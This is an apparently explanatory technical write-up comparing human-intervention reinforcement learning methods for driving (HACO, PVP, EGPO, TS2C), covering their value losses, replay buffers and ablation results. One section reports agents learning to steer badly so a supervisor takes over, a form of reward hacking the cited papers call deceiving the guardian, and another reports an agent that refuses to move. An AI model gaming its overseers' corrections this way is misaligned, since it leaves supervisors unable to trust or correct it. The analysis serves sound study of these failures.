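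### Maps of the learned values

To see what the value network had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car by hand at many positions in a scene. At each position they asked the policy for an action, calculated its proxy value and coloured the position accordingly. They show four scenes:

- A vehicle merges into the middle lane. Values are extremely low around it, and the agent changes lanes to avoid it.
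- Cones block the left lane. A large area of low values covers them.
- The agent could pass another vehicle on either side. Values are much higher on the right, and the agent passes there, which Li and colleagues link to a human preference for that side.
- The car crosses an intersection where the edges of its path are unclear. The values form a boundary that the road itself doesn't have.

The third map is the most informative because both ways around the vehicle were open. A network that had learned only to avoid obstacles would have been less likely to value the two ways differently. The preference may still be specific to the supervisor, since only one person supervised each experiment.

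These maps are weaker evidence about danger. Four scenes are too few to show how often the network misjudges a place, and Li and colleagues don't compare the values with measured crash rates. Some positions were probably rare in training because a supervisor would have kept the car away from them, so the colours there depend on how the network extrapolates.

### How large the values can become

The published loss doesn't set a scale for the proxy values, but it does allow a calculation of how far they can rise. At a takeover step the car executes a_h, so both terms of the loss act on its value. Writing Q_h for Q(s, a_h), the relevant part is

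(y − Q_h)² − βQ_h

Its slope is −2(y − Q_h) − β, which is zero at

Q_h = y + β/2

If the target y is 20 and β is 10, the expression equals −200 at Q_h = 20, falls to its minimum of −225 at Q_h = 25, and is back at −200 at Q_h = 30. Training therefore settles at 25, while TD learning alone would settle at 20. Adding a reward of 5 would have the same effect. HACO receives no reward from the simulator, but its loss has the effect of adding a reward of β/2 at every step on which the person drives.

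Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *LS-IQ* about IQ-Learn, a method that learns Q-values from demonstrations. In the version they studied, with a squared penalty, raising the expert's values and lowering the agent's values amounts to reinforcement learning with a fixed positive reward for the expert and a fixed negative one for the agent.

The hidden reward accumulates because each target contains the value of the next step. Suppose a takeover lasts n steps, the value afterwards is zero, and the agent has learned to choose the person's action throughout. Without the entropy bonus, the person's first action then has the value

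Q_h = (β/2) × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, this gives:

| Length of takeover | Value with β = 10 | Value with β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | 91 | 9.1 |
| 10 seconds | 317 | 31.7 |
| No end | 500 | 50 |

Li and colleagues used β = 10. When Peng and colleagues reimplemented HACO for the PVP paper, they used β = 1, smaller batches and a higher learning rate, so the two papers' results for HACO come from different settings. The figures in the table also depend on how the code scales the squared error, and they would all double with the factor of ½ that appears in EGPO's loss.

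Early in training the values don't build up like this, because the target y uses the value of the action the agent would choose next. If the agent would still choose an overridden action with a value of −30, then y = 0.99 × (−30) = −29.7. With β = 10, the person's action gets a value of −24.7, which is negative even though the person approved of the action.

The value of the overridden action, Q_n, has no such resting point. It appears in the loss only as βQ_n, so each unit decrease in Q_n lowers the loss by β. TD learning can't give Q_n a target because no next state is recorded for a_n. If the software stored a separate value for each action and lowered Q_n by 0.1 at every update, Q_n would be 1,000 lower after 10,000 updates and still falling.

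The loss sets no lower limit on an overridden action's value, but the neural network gives related values to similar actions in similar states. The car did execute some of those actions, so their TD targets help keep the overridden action's value from falling too far. Training also stops after a limited number of updates. In the method that Al-Hafez and colleagues studied, the car or robot executes the agent's actions too, so those actions also get TD targets. The fixed rewards then imply a highest and a lowest possible Q-value. A network's estimates can still fall outside that range, so Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the targets to it.

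When Peng and colleagues put a preference term like HACO's into PVP, the proxy values became much larger than with PVP's own loss, which agrees with the calculation. The values of executed actions and of the agent's proposals also became hard to tell apart. This is more surprising, since the preference term is supposed to separate them. Bootstrapping may raise the values of many actions together, until the gap between two values is small compared with their size.

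One remedy is to fix the values in advance. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) presents a later reward-free driving method that assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's, so both have a definite target.

### What a proxy value means

A HACO proxy value represents an order of preference, which Li and colleagues call the person's "ordinal preference". It doesn't predict distance, arrival, crashes or anything else measurable on the road. In the table, the same two-second takeover has a value of 91 or 9.1, depending on a setting that the researchers chose.

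The preference term compares only actions in the same state, so adding 100 to the value of every action in front of the cone would change neither the term nor the agent's choice there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that adding any bounded amount that depends only on the state also leaves the expert-fitting part of IQ-Learn's objective unchanged. In HACO, TD learning restricts such shifts by tying each state's value to the next state's. Comparisons between places, such as those in the value maps, therefore depend on TD learning and on the network's ability to generalise.

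Knowing which of two actions is better also doesn't reveal the best possible action. If the person steered at 0.3 and the agent proposed 0, a network could satisfy the preference with values that keep rising up to 1, where the wheel is turned fully left. The policy would then learn to steer much harder than the person did. Something like this may have happened when Peng and colleagues took agents saved at different stages of training and tested them on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay near zero. The HACO agents' steering became less stable and drifted further from zero as training went on. Peng and colleagues think the agents quickly picked up a person's most extreme actions because HACO doesn't limit proxy values.

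The scale of the proxy values is arbitrary, but it can change how the agent drives because the policy's objective combines Q with entropy and the predicted intervention cost. Suppose gentle steering has a proxy value of 12 and a predicted intervention cost of 1.5, while firm steering has 11 and 0.2. Ignoring entropy, the totals are 10.5 and 10.8, so the agent prefers to steer firmly. If both proxy values were ten times as large, the totals would be 118.5 and 109.8, and the agent would steer gently despite the higher predicted intervention cost.

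## How does proxy value propagation spread a human's corrections?

HACO's preference term only ranks the person's action against the agent's, so its proxy values have no fixed size. At every takeover step, PVP instead trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the agent's proposed action towards −1. TD learning then carries these values to other steps, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

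Peng and colleagues also left out HACO's entropy bonus and its predicted intervention cost, so a PVP policy maximises only one quantity. The choice of ±1 as the labels is therefore fairly unimportant. With labels of ±10, every value could grow tenfold and the best action in each state would stay the same. In HACO, changing the scale could alter how the agent drove.

### The two losses

The first loss applies the labels:

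L_label = E[(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²]

This average includes only takeover steps. In the cone example, the person steers at 0.3 and the agent proposes 0. If the network gives these actions values of 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6. The loss falls to zero when the values reach +1 and −1, and rises again if they go further.

The second loss is TD learning without a reward:

L_TD = E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′))²]

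This average is over all stored steps, and a is the action the car executed, whether the human or the policy chose it. Q̂ is the target network, a copy of the value network that changes slowly so that the targets don't change abruptly with every update. Peng and colleagues add the two losses together, with γ = 0.99, and train the policy μ to maximise E[Q(s, μ(s))].

The overridden action appears only in the first loss because it has no recorded next state. For the same reason, proxy value propagation labels values directly instead of assigning rewards of +1 and −1.

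PVP doesn't label steps at which nobody intervened, although the person's inaction might seem to signal approval. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method, imitates the agent's actions at these steps. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* that some of these actions lead to a takeover a moment later, so someone has to tune a setting that determines which ones to trust. PVP instead uses TD learning to assign values to all of them.

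### Versions for continuous and discrete actions

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the software can't find the maximum in the TD loss by comparing every possible action. For driving, Peng and colleagues therefore built PVP on TD3, which instead uses the action its policy would choose in the next state. TD3 also trains two value networks and calculates the target from the smaller of their estimates. According to OpenAI's guide to the algorithm, *Twin Delayed DDPG*, this helps prevent overestimation.

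For tasks with a handful of possible actions, they used a deep Q-network (DQN), which calculates a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy network. They tested this version in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent has to open a door to reach a goal in the next room. DQN normally takes some random actions to explore, but they removed these because supervisors found erratic agents tiring to correct.

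The DQN and TD3 versions spread a rejection differently. Suppose the agent reaches a state where the person's action has a value of +1 and the overridden action has a value of −1. DQN uses the value of the better action, so the previous step gets a target of 0.99. TD3, the version used for driving, uses the value of the action its policy would choose. The target is −0.99 while the policy would still choose the overridden action, and 0.99 once it has learned the correction. Low values can therefore spread backwards for a while with TD3, but they should fade as the agent learns.

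### What the squares add to HACO's preference term

Writing Q_h for Q(s, a_h) and Q_n for Q(s, a_n), the label loss for one step expands to

(Q_h − 1)² + (Q_n + 1)² = 2(Q_n − Q_h) + Q_h² + Q_n² + 2

The first part, 2(Q_n − Q_h), is the preference term that HACO takes from CQL, with a weight of 2. The constant at the end has no effect on training. PVP adds Q_h² + Q_n², a penalty that grows with the size of the values.

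With the penalty, the slope of the loss with respect to the overridden action's value, Q_n, is 2 + 2Q_n. This slope is zero at Q_n = −1, so the value can settle there, whereas in HACO it has no point at which to settle.

It also stops values from accumulating during a takeover. The person's action has both a label of 1 and a TD target y, and with equal weights the loss is smallest halfway between them:

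Q_h = (1 + y)/2

If the next state has a value of 0.9, then y = 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and Q_h settles at 0.9455, so the label raises the value by about 0.05. The increase would be smaller if y were closer to 1, and the label would lower the value if y were above 1. HACO's preference term, by contrast, always adds the same amount.

The difference is clearest in a takeover that never ends. If the agent has learned to choose the person's actions, every step has the same value, so Q = (1 + 0.99Q)/2, which gives Q = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The same calculation for HACO gave 500 with the weight Li and colleagues used.

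The halfway point depends on how the software averages the losses. If it averages the TD loss over a whole batch but the label loss over only the half that contains takeovers, the label counts twice as much as the TD target. The value in the example would then be (2 + 0.891)/3, or about 0.964.

### How far a correction reaches

If the action that steers around the cone has a value of 1, and the agent has learned to choose it, TD learning gives the steps before it these values:

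| Steps before the labelled state | Time at ten steps a second | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 second | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.37 |

The values favour actions that lead sooner to states where the agent has learned what the person would do. An action that gets the car there in five steps has a value of about 0.95, and one that takes ten steps has a value of about 0.90. This difference of 0.05 is small compared with the difference of 2 between the labels, so a modest error in the network could reverse their ranking. A correction therefore gives much clearer guidance at the takeover than a few seconds earlier.

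If the car keeps moving among unlabeled states and never reaches a labeled one, the only consistent value for those states is zero, because Q = 0.99Q has no other solution. Zero therefore acts as a neutral value between approval and rejection.

The values also take time to spread. In the driving tasks, the software makes one update after each simulator step, and each update moves the target network only 0.5% of the way towards the current network. A new value takes roughly 200 updates to show up in the targets for the previous step. If it had to travel back ten steps one at a time, that would take about 2,000 updates, or a little over three minutes of driving. It can spread faster because the network generalises between similar states.

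TD learning doesn't account for what would have happened if nobody had intervened. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) later did this by predicting the states the agent was heading toward and applying the person's correction to them too.

### When the two labels conflict

PVP's fixed labels can cause problems when the agent and the person choose nearly the same action, such as steering at 0.28 and 0.3. A smooth network can't output +1 for one of these actions and −1 for the other, and the best compromise is 0 for both. In HACO, raising the value of one action and lowering the value of the other would mostly cancel out.

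If the TD target is y and the two actions share a value Q, the loss is

(Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² + (Q − y)²

which is smallest at Q = y/3. A target of 0.9 would give a value of only 0.3, even though the agent and the person both want to steer this way. The published loss makes no exception for agreement. The effect should be small if the person hands back control promptly, and larger if they keep driving after the danger has passed.

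A label of −1 may also fall on the wrong action. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the agent stopped making progress or lost some of the progress it had made. The action at the moment of the takeover was hardly worse than actions at other times.

MiniGrid avoids part of this problem because the screen shows the agent's proposed action before it happens, and the person presses a key to approve it or chooses another. But the labels can still contradict each other if the person behaves inconsistently. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid and has no memory, so two different situations can look identical to it. In the instructions published with the PVP code on the research group's GitHub account, metadriverse, the demonstrator describes always going anticlockwise round the room until reaching the door. If the demonstrator sometimes went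 the other way, the same action in the same view could be labelled +1 on one visit and −1 on the next.

### Actions without a label

In any state, the training data can fix an action's value in two ways, and most actions have neither:

| Action | Label | TD target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's action in a takeover | +1 | Yes |
| The agent's overridden action | −1 | No |
| The agent's action when driving unaided | None | Yes |
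| Any action that nobody labelled or executed | None | No |

For actions in the last row, the value depends entirely on how the network generalises. Near the cone, a steering angle of 0 is labelled −1 and 0.3 is labelled +1. A straight line through these points would give 0.6 a value of +3, so the policy could learn to oversteer, as in HACO. The penalty on large values doesn't prevent this directly, since it applies only to the two labelled actions.

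Further practice can correct the mistake. If the agent tries 0.6, the person may override it, which labels that action −1. If the person lets it pass, the action gets a TD target from the next state. This is an advantage over learning from fixed recordings, where nobody tests an overvalued action, but it requires more takeovers from the person.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that compare pairs of actions, including PVP, because many policies can rank one action above another and still choose bad actions elsewhere, particularly if an action consists of many numbers. This criticism applies somewhat less to PVP, which sets values for the two actions as well as their order, and adds TD targets for the actions the car executes. Neither covers the last row of the table, though. Peng, Liu and Zhou acknowledge that PVP doesn't explicitly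 keep the policy close to human behaviour, and their later version for robots adds a behaviour-cloning loss that does.

The published losses also put no hard ceiling on the values. The highest label is 1 and every TD target is 0.99 times another value, so no value should exceed 1 if the network fits everything perfectly. This number is listed in the settings as a "Q value bound", but the losses use it only as a target for labelled actions, so a network can overshoot it. In *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) found that the value estimates of agents learning from examples of success exceeded the theoretical limit, and introduced a penalty on values in response.

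### The end of a drive

The last step of a drive needs special treatment, since no later step follows it. Standard TD3 handles this with a marker d, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise:

y = r + γ(1 − d) × (smaller estimate of the next state's value)

At the end of an episode, the target is the reward alone. PVP has no reward, so this rule would give the last step a target of zero whether the car arrived at its destination or left the road.

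Peng and colleagues' published TD loss doesn't include the end-of-episode marker, and the instructions for the code don't mention the end of an episode. If the software keeps TD3's usual rule, leaving the road and arriving both have a target value of 0, while driving on towards a labelled state could be worth up to 0.99. That would help the agent avoid leaving the road, but it would also give it a slight reason not to arrive. If the person drives the last step, the label raises that step's value to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

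Without the marker, the target would depend on the network's estimate for the state after the end. No stored step starts from that state, so nothing in the data would correct the estimate.

In either case, PVP gives the agent no credit for the arrival itself. The agent reaches destinations because it has learned to act as the person did when driving to them.

### Two buffers and the problem of forgetting

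HACO keeps all its steps in one buffer and draws from them at random. As the agent improves, the person intervenes less, so takeovers make up a shrinking share of what the agent learns from. Suppose the person drives 5,000 of the first 10,000 steps and then never intervenes again. A random batch of 100 steps would contain about 50 takeover steps at step 10,000, but only 12 or 13 by step 40,000.

Peng and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes failed to accelerate from rest at the start of a drive, even after the person had demonstrated it several times. Pulling away takes only a few seconds, so the buffer contains very few examples of it. The agent could learn to pull away and then forget how as training on thousands of other steps changed the network, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

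PVP stores takeovers in a human buffer and unaided driving in an agent buffer, then draws half of each batch from each buffer. In the example above, suppose 100 of the 5,000 human steps show the car pulling away. By step 40,000, if all steps were stored in a single buffer, only about one in four random batches of 100 would contain such a step. With PVP's sampling, each batch would contain about one on average.

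Equal sampling helps more when the person drives less. In the MetaDrive experiments with a keyboard, the person controlled 37% of all steps, so by the end equal sampling had raised the share of human steps in the sampled data only from 37% to 50%. With a gamepad, the person controlled 19%, so the share rose from 19% to 50%. Early in training, equal sampling can instead give extra weight to the agent's steps, because Peng and colleagues advised supervisors to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, and the human buffer may then hold most of the data.

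Equal sampling also doesn't favour rare demonstrations over common ones within the human buffer. If the person spends most of their time correcting the steering, demonstrations of pulling away remain a small part of the human half. Peng and colleagues suggest prioritised replay, which draws some steps more often than others, as a possible improvement.

Other methods divide their data in similar ways. RLPD draws one batch from recorded data and another from new practice, then joins them. RLinf's *Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD)* calls this symmetric sampling. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a later method for robots, stores human corrections in both its demonstration buffer and its online buffer.

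### Removing one part at a time

TD learning seems to matter most. When Peng and colleagues removed the TD loss in MetaDrive but kept the labels, the success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220. The agent still collected about 71% as much reward per drive as the full version, which suggests that it often covered a good part of the route before failing. It may have learned what to do at the takeovers but not how to drive between them.

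They tested other changes in CARLA:

| Version of PVP | Steps driven by the person | Share of route completed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| No balanced buffers | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| No agent buffer | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| CQL loss instead of fixed labels | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Reward added | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Removing the agent buffer leaves TD learning with only the takeover steps, so values can't spread along the agent's own driving. The drop to 0.33 supports the MetaDrive result. The version with the CQL loss did worst even though the person drove more steps than in any other row, so a lack of demonstrations probably isn't the reason. Its poor performance fits the earlier calculation that values can grow without limit under a preference term alone.

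Peng and colleagues ran the full method more than once, but each of the other rows comes from a single run, as does the MetaDrive result without TD learning. They also tested each agent at several points in training and reported its best result, which tends to make every version look better.

The CARLA tests were probably small, too. The success rates of the single runs are all very close to multiples of one fifteenth (5/15, 4/15 and 7/15), as they would be if each agent had driven 15 test routes. The difference between 0.33 and 0.27 would then be one drive. If an agent's true success rate were one third, its measured rate over 15 drives would typically vary by about 0.12 by chance.

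The person also drove fewer than half as many steps without balanced buffers as with the full method, so some of the drop in performance could come from having fewer demonstrations. A human supervisor can't repeat exactly the same takeovers for two different agents.

The evidence for TD learning is still fairly strong, because the gap of 0.64 in MetaDrive is far larger than the spread of 0.04 between runs of the full method. The CARLA results make it likely that the other parts help, but they can't show which of them matters most. Peng and colleagues didn't test the +1 and −1 labels separately, so it isn't clear how much the agent gains from learning what to avoid.

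### Adding a reward

Peng and colleagues found no benefit from giving PVP the simulator's reward. With the reward, the success rate fell from 0.857 ± 0.04 to 0.755 in MetaDrive and from 0.73 ± 0.08 to 0.47 in CARLA. The agent with the reward crashed slightly less often during testing in MetaDrive (0.77 versus 0.90 times per drive), but that difference is within the spread between runs. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward might not match what people want from a driver.

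A mismatch in scale between the reward and the labels could explain the results just as well. The reward gives one point per metre, while the labels are only +1 and −1. A car travelling at about 29 km/h covers 0.8 metres per step, so over a long drive its discounted reward comes to about 80. If the TD target for the person's action is 80 and the label is 1, the value settles at around 40. The label for a good action would therefore have halved that action's value, unless the researchers rescaled the reward or the labels.

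These two single runs therefore show that one particular reward, added in one way, didn't help. Other methods have successfully combined human interventions with a reward. *GAINS* (2026) uses interventions and a sparse reward, which the agent receives only occasionally, and adapts its value loss to the scale of the reward. It trained agents more efficiently than existing intervention-based methods, in simulation and on two real robotic systems.

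Whether a reward adds anything also depends on what the agent can already learn from the takeovers. Peng and colleagues encouraged supervisors to step in for danger, for traffic violations, and whenever the agent did something they wouldn't do themselves. Such takeovers carry information about progress and style as well as safety, while a supervisor who only prevents emergencies provides much less. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) argue in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* that avoiding interventions is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in many realistic settings. For example, a car that waits at the side of the road might never trigger an emergency stop, but it would not reach its destination.

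## Why might an agent provoke takeovers, and what prevents it?

An agent can learn to drive badly until the supervisor steps in. Good driving usually follows a takeover, and training can give part of the credit for it to the mistake that made the takeover necessary. The opposite failure is to avoid takeovers without learning to drive, for example by waiting at the side of the road.

To provoke takeovers, an agent needs only a value network that has learned to give high values to actions that tend to come just before them. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of a supervisor. The papers on EGPO and HACO both describe the behavior as a kind of cheating, in which the agent "deceives" the guardian or "deliberately" abuses the human's help.

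### How a mistake can earn a high value

The incentive to provoke takeovers is easiest to see in TS2C. Xue and colleagues calculate the TD target for a step using the action that the behaviour policy (agent and expert together) would take in the next state. If the expert is about to take over, the target therefore includes the value of the expert's driving.

Suppose an agent that still drives poorly is near the edge of the road. If it steers back to the middle, it keeps control and can expect a return of 20 from the next state onwards. If it steers towards the edge, the expert takes over, and the expected return is 40. Leaving out the reward for the step and the entropy bonus, the targets are 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 and 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The network therefore learns a higher value for steering towards the edge. This works as long as the expert can rescue the car, but during a test there is no expert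 and the car leaves the road.

EGPO and HACO are less direct, because their targets use the action the agent would choose in the next state. If the supervisor would override that action, the network has to estimate that action's value from similar actions the car did execute, which in takeover states are the supervisor's. A bad action can therefore receive nearly as high a value as the correction that replaced it. Li and colleagues make the related point that HACO's proxy values describe how well the agent and the person drive together, so an agent that maximises them can fail when it drives alone.

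### What happened without a penalty

Both groups of experiments included a version with no penalty for takeovers, and Li and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, discussed below.

| Version | Test success rate | Reward per test drive | Safety violations per test drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EGPO, full method | 0.85 | 388 | 0.56 |
| EGPO, no penalty | 0.00 | 38 | 1.00 |
| HACO, full method | 0.83 | 349 | 0.79 |
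| HACO, no penalty | 0.00 | 85 | 1.07 |
| HACO, constant penalty | 0.00 | 23 | 0.42 |

Without the penalty, the EGPO agent drove straight for the edge of the road. Peng and colleagues also found that takeovers became extremely frequent during training, as one would expect if the agent had learned to rely on the guardian. They ran each version with five random seeds, and the violation count without the penalty was 1.00 in all five, so every run failed in the same way.

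The HACO agent without a penalty also drove directly towards the edge, and Li and colleagues give the same explanation. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single run with one human supervisor. An agent can also score zero for other reasons. When Peng and colleagues tested HACO with its penalty for the PVP paper, it reached no destinations when the supervisor used a gamepad.

Both ablations kept the value-loss term that lowers the values of the agent's actions in takeover states, but that term wasn't enough to prevent the failure. This matters for PVP, which has no other protection.

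### Paying the agent for human driving

Peng and colleagues ran into the problem again while developing PVP. In a preliminary experiment, they tried the simple approach of treating the person's approval as a reward, giving +1 for every step that the person controlled. The policy learned nothing, however much help it received.

The paper explains that the agent could collect the most reward by always misbehaving, so that the person never gave back control. The arithmetic supports this explanation. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a ten-second takeover is worth about 63 points and a permanent one is worth 100, while an agent that drives to its destination without help earns nothing. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so it is hard to say how quickly or completely the agent learned to misbehave in this way.

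The natural fix, also giving the overridden actions a reward of −1, doesn't work with TD learning because an overridden action has no next state of its own.

Using the recorded next state to value the overridden action would give the agent credit for the person's rescue. If that state has a value of 50, the target for the person's action is 1 + 49.5 = 50.5, and the target for the overridden action is −1 + 49.5 = 48.5. Steering off the road would look almost as good as steering away from the edge. Peng and colleagues also rule out carrying out the rejected action to observe its result, since that may be dangerous in a real car.

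Penalizing the last action the car executed *before* the takeover would avoid the difficulty, because that action has a recorded next state. TS2C uses this kind of penalty, while EGPO and HACO predict future takeovers with a separate network.

### EGPO's limit on takeovers

EGPO treats takeovers as a budget. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within a limit C:

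maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ C

Here c is 1 for each step that the guardian controls and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues set C to 20 steps per drive. They equate 200,000 steps with 11 hours of driving, so 20 steps is about four seconds.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a price. A second value network predicts how many takeover steps will follow each action, and the policy's objective falls by λ for each predicted step. The PID controller sets the price from δ, the average number of takeover steps per drive minus 20. With the published settings, the rule is

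λ = 5δ + 0.01 × (sum of all δ so far) + 0.1 × (latest change in δ)

Suppose the guardian controls 24 steps in an average drive, so δ = 4. If the values of δ so far add up to 100, and δ has just fallen by 2, then λ = 20 + 1 − 0.2 = 20.8. One extra takeover step now loses the agent slightly more than the 20 points it earns for arriving, so it no longer gains by provoking the guardian. λ can't be negative, and it drops to zero once takeovers fall well below the limit.

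The limit therefore allows the agent a few seconds of help in each drive without penalty. This seems to do little harm, since the finished agents drove almost as well as their expert. But if the switch is so strict that the expert drives all the time, no policy can meet the limit, and Peng and colleagues note that the penalty weight λ then becomes very large and damages training.

### HACO's cosine cost

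HACO has no budget. It charges the agent once per takeover, at the first step, by an amount that depends on how much the two drivers disagree:

C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Write each action as (steering, acceleration), and suppose the agent heads straight for a cone with the action (0, 0.5). Two different people might respond like this:

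- One keeps accelerating but steers left, with the action (0.3, 0.4). Both arrows have a length of 0.5, so the cosine is (0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.8, and the cost is 0.2.
- The other steers left and brakes, with the action (0.3, −0.4). The cosine is −0.8, and the cost is 1.8.

The agent made the same mistake both times, but the second person's response costs it nine times as much.

The formula also ignores the size of an action. If the agent brakes at −0.1 when the person brakes at −1, with no steering in either case, the cost is zero, although the difference could decide whether the car stops in time. But if the agent steers at 0.01 and the person at −0.01, with no acceleration in either case, the cost is at its maximum of 2, although the two actions have almost the same effect on the car.

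A network learns to predict the future cost of each action by TD learning:

Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[Q_int(s′, a′)]

This spreads the penalty to earlier steps. If a takeover carries a penalty of 1.8 and nothing else goes wrong, an action ten steps earlier has a predicted penalty of about 1.63. So the agent has a reason to avoid approaching the cone, as well as the final action that triggers the takeover. For the overridden action itself, though, the next state in the buffer is the one the person's steering produced. The formula therefore penalizes the action for the takeover but also credits it with what happens after the person rescues the car, which is a kind of credit PVP was designed to avoid.

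I find it surprising that a penalty of at most 2 could make so much difference. Under HACO's loss, as calculated earlier, the proxy value of a two-second takeover could eventually reach about 91 with the published settings, which the penalty could hardly offset. But the values may have stayed far smaller in the 30,000 steps of training. The penalty may also have helped by working partly as an imitation signal, since it falls as the agent's action gets closer in direction to the person's.

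### TS2C's penalty one step earlier

TS2C subtracts its penalty directly from the reward in the TD target:

y = r − λT(s′) + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π_b(a′ | s′)]

T(s′) is 1 if the expert controls the next state and 0 otherwise. Xue and colleagues set λ to 1. The penalty applies to the agent's last executed action before the takeover, which brought the car into the state where the expert stepped in.

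It also falls on most of the expert's own actions. In a takeover of 20 steps, the first 19 each lead to another state under the expert's control, so each loses a point too. The discounted total is about 18.2. In the earlier example, this would reduce the target for steering towards the edge from 39.6 to 21.4, which is still more than the 19.8 for steering back to the middle. A takeover of 30 steps would reduce it to 13.6, so the agent would do better to keep control.

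Whether the penalty is large enough therefore depends on the rewards and on how long takeovers last. Xue and colleagues say that λ may need adjusting to the reward scale in other environments. They found the penalty was important to TS2C's performance in MetaDrive. The value-based switch probably also helps, because it keeps takeovers rare.

### An agent that refuses to move

A penalty can also discourage driving altogether. When Li and colleagues replaced HACO's cosine cost with a constant cost of 1 for a takeover, the agent never moved from its starting position during testing.

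"Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization" attributes the failure of a constant takeover cost to late takeovers. People need a moment to react, so the takeover may begin after the agent has already started to correct itself. Suppose the agent heads for the cone, then turns left with the action (0.25, 0.4) just as the person takes over with (0.3, 0.4). The agent's action is correct, but it still receives a cost of 1. If this happens often enough, the agent can't learn which actions cause takeovers, only that takeovers happen when the car is moving.

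The cosine cost of the same late takeover is only about 0.004. This small cost protects the correct action, but it also leaves the original mistake almost unpenalized, because HACO assigns no cost to the steps before the takeover except what it passes back from the takeover's first step. The preference term doesn't help much either, since it compares the same two nearly identical actions.

The cosine cost may also discourage the agent more directly from standing still. If the agent brakes while the person accelerates, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. A small steering correction might cost 0.2. Under the constant cost, both takeovers cost 1, so an agent that needs many small corrections while driving incurs a much higher total cost than one that needs a single takeover to start moving. Li and colleagues ran the constant cost only once, so this explanation is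 as tentative as theirs.

A penalty for takeovers gives an agent a reason to avoid them by any means it has. None of these agents had an action that could block a takeover, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would resist interruption.

### Why PVP might not need a penalty

PVP has no explicit penalty for takeovers, and its TD loss can assign a high value to actions that lead to one. Suppose the agent steers towards the edge of the road and the person doesn't react yet. In the next state, the agent proposes to keep going, and the person takes over and steers back. PVP labels steering back +1 and continuing −1. The published TD loss uses the value of the best action in the next state, so the target for the first step towards the edge is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

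The target for an unlabelled action should go no higher than that. If the car had stayed in the middle of its lane, 50 steps from the nearest labelled state, the value would be only about 0.61, so the network can learn to prefer the edge.

The −1 label may still prevent the agent from provoking takeovers. To cause one, the agent must approach the edge and then propose an action that the person rejects. Near the edge, steering back has a value of +1 and continuing has a value of −1, so a policy that maximises value will steer back without a takeover.

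The failed experiment with rewards had no such safeguard. It gave a reward of +1 for the person being in control and did not lower the value of the rejected action. PVP assigns the high value to the action rather than to the takeover, so an agent that steers back on its own loses nothing. Because the values don't add up over time, long takeovers are no more attractive than short ones.

The TD3 version that Peng and colleagues used for driving adds some protection early in training, because the target for driving toward the edge stays low until the agent has learned to steer back.

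The argument has some gaps, though:

- The agent could learn to seek out near misses. It would approach the edge, steer back in time and never cause a takeover, but a small error during a test could put it off the road. An early takeover would prevent this by labelling the approach itself −1, so much depends on when the person reacts.
- A label covers only the action that the agent proposed. Other bad actions in the same state may keep high values until the person has overridden them too.
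- EGPO and HACO also lowered the values of the agent's actions in takeover states, and without a separate penalty they failed completely. PVP's fixed labels may work better than their preference terms, but nobody has shown that this is the reason it avoids the problem.

The results suggest provoked takeovers weren't common. PVP agents needed less help as training went on, and they reached most of their destinations in MetaDrive without a supervisor. An agent that depended on takeovers could not have done that. But Peng and colleagues didn't test PVP with an added intervention cost or count near misses, so a milder tendency to provoke takeovers could have gone unnoticed.

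### Dividing the credit for a shared success

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later addressed a different form of the same problem in robotics. It trained vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its method, HABC, learns from whether each attempt at a task succeeded. If a robot fumbles a bag but finishes the task after a person repositions the bag, the attempt counts as a success, and crediting every step would reinforce the fumble. If the attempt fails despite the person's help, blaming every step would penalise the person's correction.

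HABC divides each attempt according to who was in control:

| Part of the attempt | How HABC uses it |
| --- | --- |
| The robot's actions before the last takeover | Gives them no success or failure label |
| The person's actions | Imitates them, and learns about progress from the successful ones |
| The robot's actions after the last takeover | Labels them with the final result |

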